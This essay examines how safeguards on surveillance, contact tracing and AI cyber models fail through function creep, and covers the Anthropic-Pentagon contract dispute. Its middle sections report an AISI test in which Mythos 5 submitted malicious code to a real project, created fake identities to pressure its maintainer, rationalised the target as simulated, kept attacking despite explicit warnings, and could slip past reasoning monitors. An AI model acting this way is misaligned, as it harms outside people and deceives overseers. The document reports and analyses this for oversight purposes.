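Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also contacted police about users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Brinsa counts this as one of two referrals in six weeks. The other involved a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa says Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

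Singapore's parliament set out in law the seven categories of crime for which police can use tracing data. But the threshold for referring a chatbot conversation to police is company policy, and OpenAI changed its policy without a vote or a public consultation. A company could reduce the risk of function creep by deleting conversations at once or running the model on the user's own device, but it would then miss some real threats. As long as it keeps readable conversations, police can demand them with a court order, whatever its policy on volunteering them.

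### When a design is enough

Germany used two kinds of pandemic app. Its official warning app used the Apple and Google system. Many restaurants and bars used a private app called Luca, which recorded visitors' contact details. Luca encrypted the details so that a health office could read them only if the venue released them.

In November 2021 a man fell after leaving a bar in Mainz and later died. Police wanted witnesses, and the health office persuaded the bar to release its guest records by acting as if a guest had been infected. Police obtained details of 21 people, although German law forbade this use. Prosecutors later apologized. Police could not have obtained such a list from the official app, because it never collected names.

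Luca's split key was a technical safeguard, but it failed because both holders cooperated. Apple's rule about two child protection organizations had the same weakness. Such measures make misuse harder, but they depend on someone refusing. A design can stop a new use without anyone's refusal only if the necessary data do not exist, or if nobody who might be ordered to hand them over can read them.

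For contact tracing, this means a government has to choose before the launch whether to keep a record of who has been exposed. It needs that record to call them, but police may eventually want it too. If the government keeps the record, a strict law passed at the start would be the next best protection. Singapore's law seems to have worked well, but it came ten months after the app.

Message scanning is harder to confine because people's phones hold readable copies of their messages. End-to-end encryption keeps those copies from the company's servers, but it does not stop software on the phone from checking a message before it is encrypted. If the final EU law allows that, companies could search what people write without breaking the encryption. The limits on what they search for would then depend on a list, a classifier and the wording of the law.

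## Can suppliers confine cyber and military AI to defensive use?

Unlike software that checks images against a list of known abuse images, an AI model that looks for security flaws can't be confined to defensive use by a list, because the same flaw is useful to someone who wants to repair it and to someone who wants to break in. Suppliers therefore have to confine these models mainly by choosing who may use them and monitoring what users do. A military customer may refuse to accept such limits from a company.

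### The same work for repair and attack

A hospital might hire a security firm to test its appointment system. A tester enters input that the programmers did not expect, notices that the software reveals part of another patient's record, and works out how much an outsider could obtain this way. The tester then writes a short demonstration, since programmers may not take a flaw seriously until someone proves that it matters. A thief would follow the same steps, but would then use the demonstration to steal records instead of sending it to the hospital.

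Even a security fix can help attackers. Once a software company releases one, attackers can compare the new version with the old to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated.

The difference between the tester and the thief is permission. The hospital agreed to the test, limited it to one system, and can sue a tester who goes further. An AI model usually cannot check any of this. A thief can type "I am authorized to test this system," just as a police officer can type "investigation" as the reason for a license plate search.

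### The supplier's safeguards

Suppliers combine several safeguards, each with its own weakness:

| Safeguard | What the supplier does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Offers its strongest model only to customers it has checked | A checked customer can still misuse the model |
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests, and often adds a classifier that blocks them | Attackers can describe their work as defense |
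| Monitoring | Searches users' conversations for misuse and closes accounts | It often comes too late to prevent the harm |
| Usage policy | Forbids certain uses in its terms | The supplier has to find out and be willing to lose the customer |
| Removal of training material | Leaves texts about cyberattacks out of the training data | The model may learn the same skills from ordinary programming |

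These safeguards can conflict. A classifier strict enough to stop a thief would often also stop a hospital's security tester. Anthropic deals with this by offering two versions of its technology. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those classifiers and is offered by invitation only, for defensive work. This arrangement is sensible for defenders, but it depends heavily on whom Anthropic invites. Flock Safety, by comparison, left most decisions about sharing license plate data to its customers.

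Most of these safeguards also require the supplier to run the model on its own computers. If the supplier publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a private copy that the supplier can't monitor and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart examined one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive work even before any tampering.

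### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing cyberattack material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how the model did on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

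This comparison is better than most because the two new versions differed mainly in the removed material. Removing it reduced the model's successes by about a tenth and its improvement over K3 by only a sixth. Most of the skill probably came from better general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to improve and could not easily separate from hacking.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, not to make its model harmless, and by that standard it succeeded. A rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, which the uncut version would have beaten but the released version did not. But a thief can download DeepSeek's model instead, so such restraint works only if competitors also exercise it.

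Removing training data may also be possible to undo. In October 2026 AISI reported that it was an effective safeguard for open models of proteins, but that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, might reverse it. Hacking may differ from biology, though attackers should have little trouble finding texts about hacking to train on. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

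The published scores measure only attack skills. Defenders need much the same skills to judge whether a flaw is dangerous, so the removal may have hurt defenders as much as it hurt attackers. Moonshot could find out by testing how well both versions repair flaws. If the released version repaired almost as many as the other, the removal would have favored defense.

### Withholding the discovery

A supplier can also restrict access to what a model has found. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they test models before release for the ability to find such weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time to act.

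They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and have not named any algorithm, and they will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker, wait for a repair, and then publish. That works less well for a mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm, because no single company can repair it and everyone who relies on the algorithm has to switch to another. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, but withholding the name leaves the owners of affected systems unsure how urgently they need to act. The companies say the US government's newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, so people can switch without knowing the details.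 Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

This seems a reasonable way to treat such a discovery, but it requires a lot of trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The National Security Agency, which issued a warning about the discoveries, protects sensitive government networks but also intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness that endangers those networks could also help it intercept. No public evidence shows that the agency has used these findings for interception, but outsiders cannot check. The two companies also cannot stop a laboratory elsewhere from making the same discovery.

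### Defenders inside other people's computers

Governments sometimes defend a network by entering machines that belong to somebody else. In early 2021, hackers broke into many Microsoft Exchange email servers and left small malicious programs that let them return. Many owners removed these programs, but others didn't know about them or couldn't remove them.

In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malicious programs that one group of hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned servers. A federal court in Texas had approved the operation, which needed no machine learning. The FBI did not ask the owners beforehand but tried to notify them afterward. It copied the programs as evidence, but did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for other malicious software.

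The FBI's operation probably protected many of the servers' owners from further theft. But the court rule behind the warrant concerns searching for and seizing evidence, and the FBI extended it to cleaning up after a crime. The main safeguard was that the warrant was narrow and named what the FBI could remove. An order to "secure" the servers would have let agents look through much more of them.

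In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defense", which lets the police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The government may also analyze technical data, such as network addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, but in an emergency officials may act first and inform it afterward. The government planned to have the whole system working by 2027.

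These powers are not function creep as Koops defines it, because parliament debated them openly. Oversight still matters, since attackers often work through hijacked computers. A server that Japan disables in another country might belong to a small business whose owner knows nothing about the attack and can't vote in Japan. The commission will protect such people only if it is willing to refuse requests and emergencies remain rare.

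### A test that reached a real project

An AI agent can enter a stranger's system without a warrant or approval from a commission. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could find protected data in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

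In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm outside the test.

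AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the suppliers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Training was supposed to keep the models within the task, but it failed for Mythos 5. AISI admitted that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". These conditions are closer to those of an invited customer, who also gets Mythos 5 without the classifiers, and differ a good deal from ordinary use.

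### What the replay showed

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case for AISI with a simulated internet, so nothing could reach a real person. During a long task, the model periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the malicious submission and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

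After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified this by concluding that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they had little information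 about the training with which to test that idea.

Suppliers increasingly use software monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. A monitor may miss misconduct if the reasoning contains an excuse for it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

They also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

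| Model | Supplier | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning gave different grounds for holding back. Opus 5.5's mainly stated that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier.

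### Training or awareness of the test

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling Mythos 5's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI agree that the company's newer models attacked far less often, but they differ on the reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized a test. In just 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the task might be a test of its conduct, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

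More simulated tests may not settle this, because a model that recognizes one simulation may recognize the next. Records of real work would be better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. The company found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

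An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. While collecting material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that it had missed some transcripts. Reading logs can evidently uncover an agent's misconduct long after it happens, but here too the prospect of outside review helped.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These controls limit what an agent can reach, so they should help whether or not its training has improved.

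The European Commission may demand more. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had hacked outside systems during tests. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, most of the Commission's powers over a model would apply only after its release, although these incidents happened during tests.

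### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AISI could tighten its own tests, but a supplier has much less control over a military customer. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department began in 2024, and its 2025 renewal was worth up to $200 million. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

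In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The Pentagon replied that it couldn't let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Neither side's public case relied on evidence that the Pentagon had already used Claude for either purpose.

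Besides ending the contract, the Trump administration told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which Urwin (2026) calls unprecedented for an American company. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also restricts contractors, though Amodei maintained that it applies only to their use of Claude in work for the department.

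Other suppliers accepted different terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department at the end of February. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also reflected the company's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to autonomous weapons without human responsibility for the use of force. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier. The department therefore had alternatives to Anthropic before its deadline for the company passed, or very soon afterward.

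### Two rulings on two labels

The department had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, it argued that the government was punishing the company for its views, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled against the government, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

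On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other label, in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two decisions are compatible because they concern different legal powers, though they give different impressions of the government's motives. Neither court ruled that Anthropic had to sell Claude for surveillance or weapons, or that the military had to accept Anthropic's limits.

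The September ruling left Anthropic excluded from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company disagreed with the decision and was considering further review. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling too. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost a large customer, and the limits do not bind any company that now supplies the department in its place.

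### Should a company have a veto?

The department has a good argument about emergencies, when a commander whose defenses depend on a model can't stop to negotiate with its supplier over whether shooting down a missile counts as autonomous warfare. Voters also can't remove a company's executives as they can a government. People who support Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier forbade using its model to help an ally or investigate war crimes. Apple and Google used a similar power when they blocked a change the British health service wanted to make to its contact-tracing app.

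The department's promise to keep its uses "lawful" is a poor safeguard against function creep in surveillance, because much privacy law exempts national security. American agencies have bought commercial brokers' location data, which they might otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain. With a capable model, analysts could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people, perhaps without breaking any law. Congress has not specifically debated that use, but a supplier's refusal at least makes the proposed use public.

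Anthropic also had different reasons for its two limits. Its objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. A model's maker is well placed to judge that, just as an aircraft manufacturer is well placed to set a maximum speed. This objection should weaken if models become reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance concerns citizens' rights, on which a software company has no special authority. That objection will probably become more important as models improve, because better models make surveillance cheaper.

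A supplier's veto also protects less than either side suggests. The department can switch to another company if several sell similar models, though it would lose time and perhaps some quality. If only one company has a suitable model, its terms have almost the force of law, although nobody voted for them. A supplier will also struggle to enforce its terms on classified networks, where it may not be able to see what the customer does.

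On balance, a company should be free to refuse to sell its product for specific purposes if it states them before the customer relies on the product. Switching a model off in the middle of an operation would be much harder to defend. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, but few suppliers will refuse anything if it can also damage their other business for refusing.

That still leaves the decision with whichever companies lead the market. Congress could settle both questions for all of them. It could, for example, require a court order before the military used any company's AI model to analyze Americans' location records.
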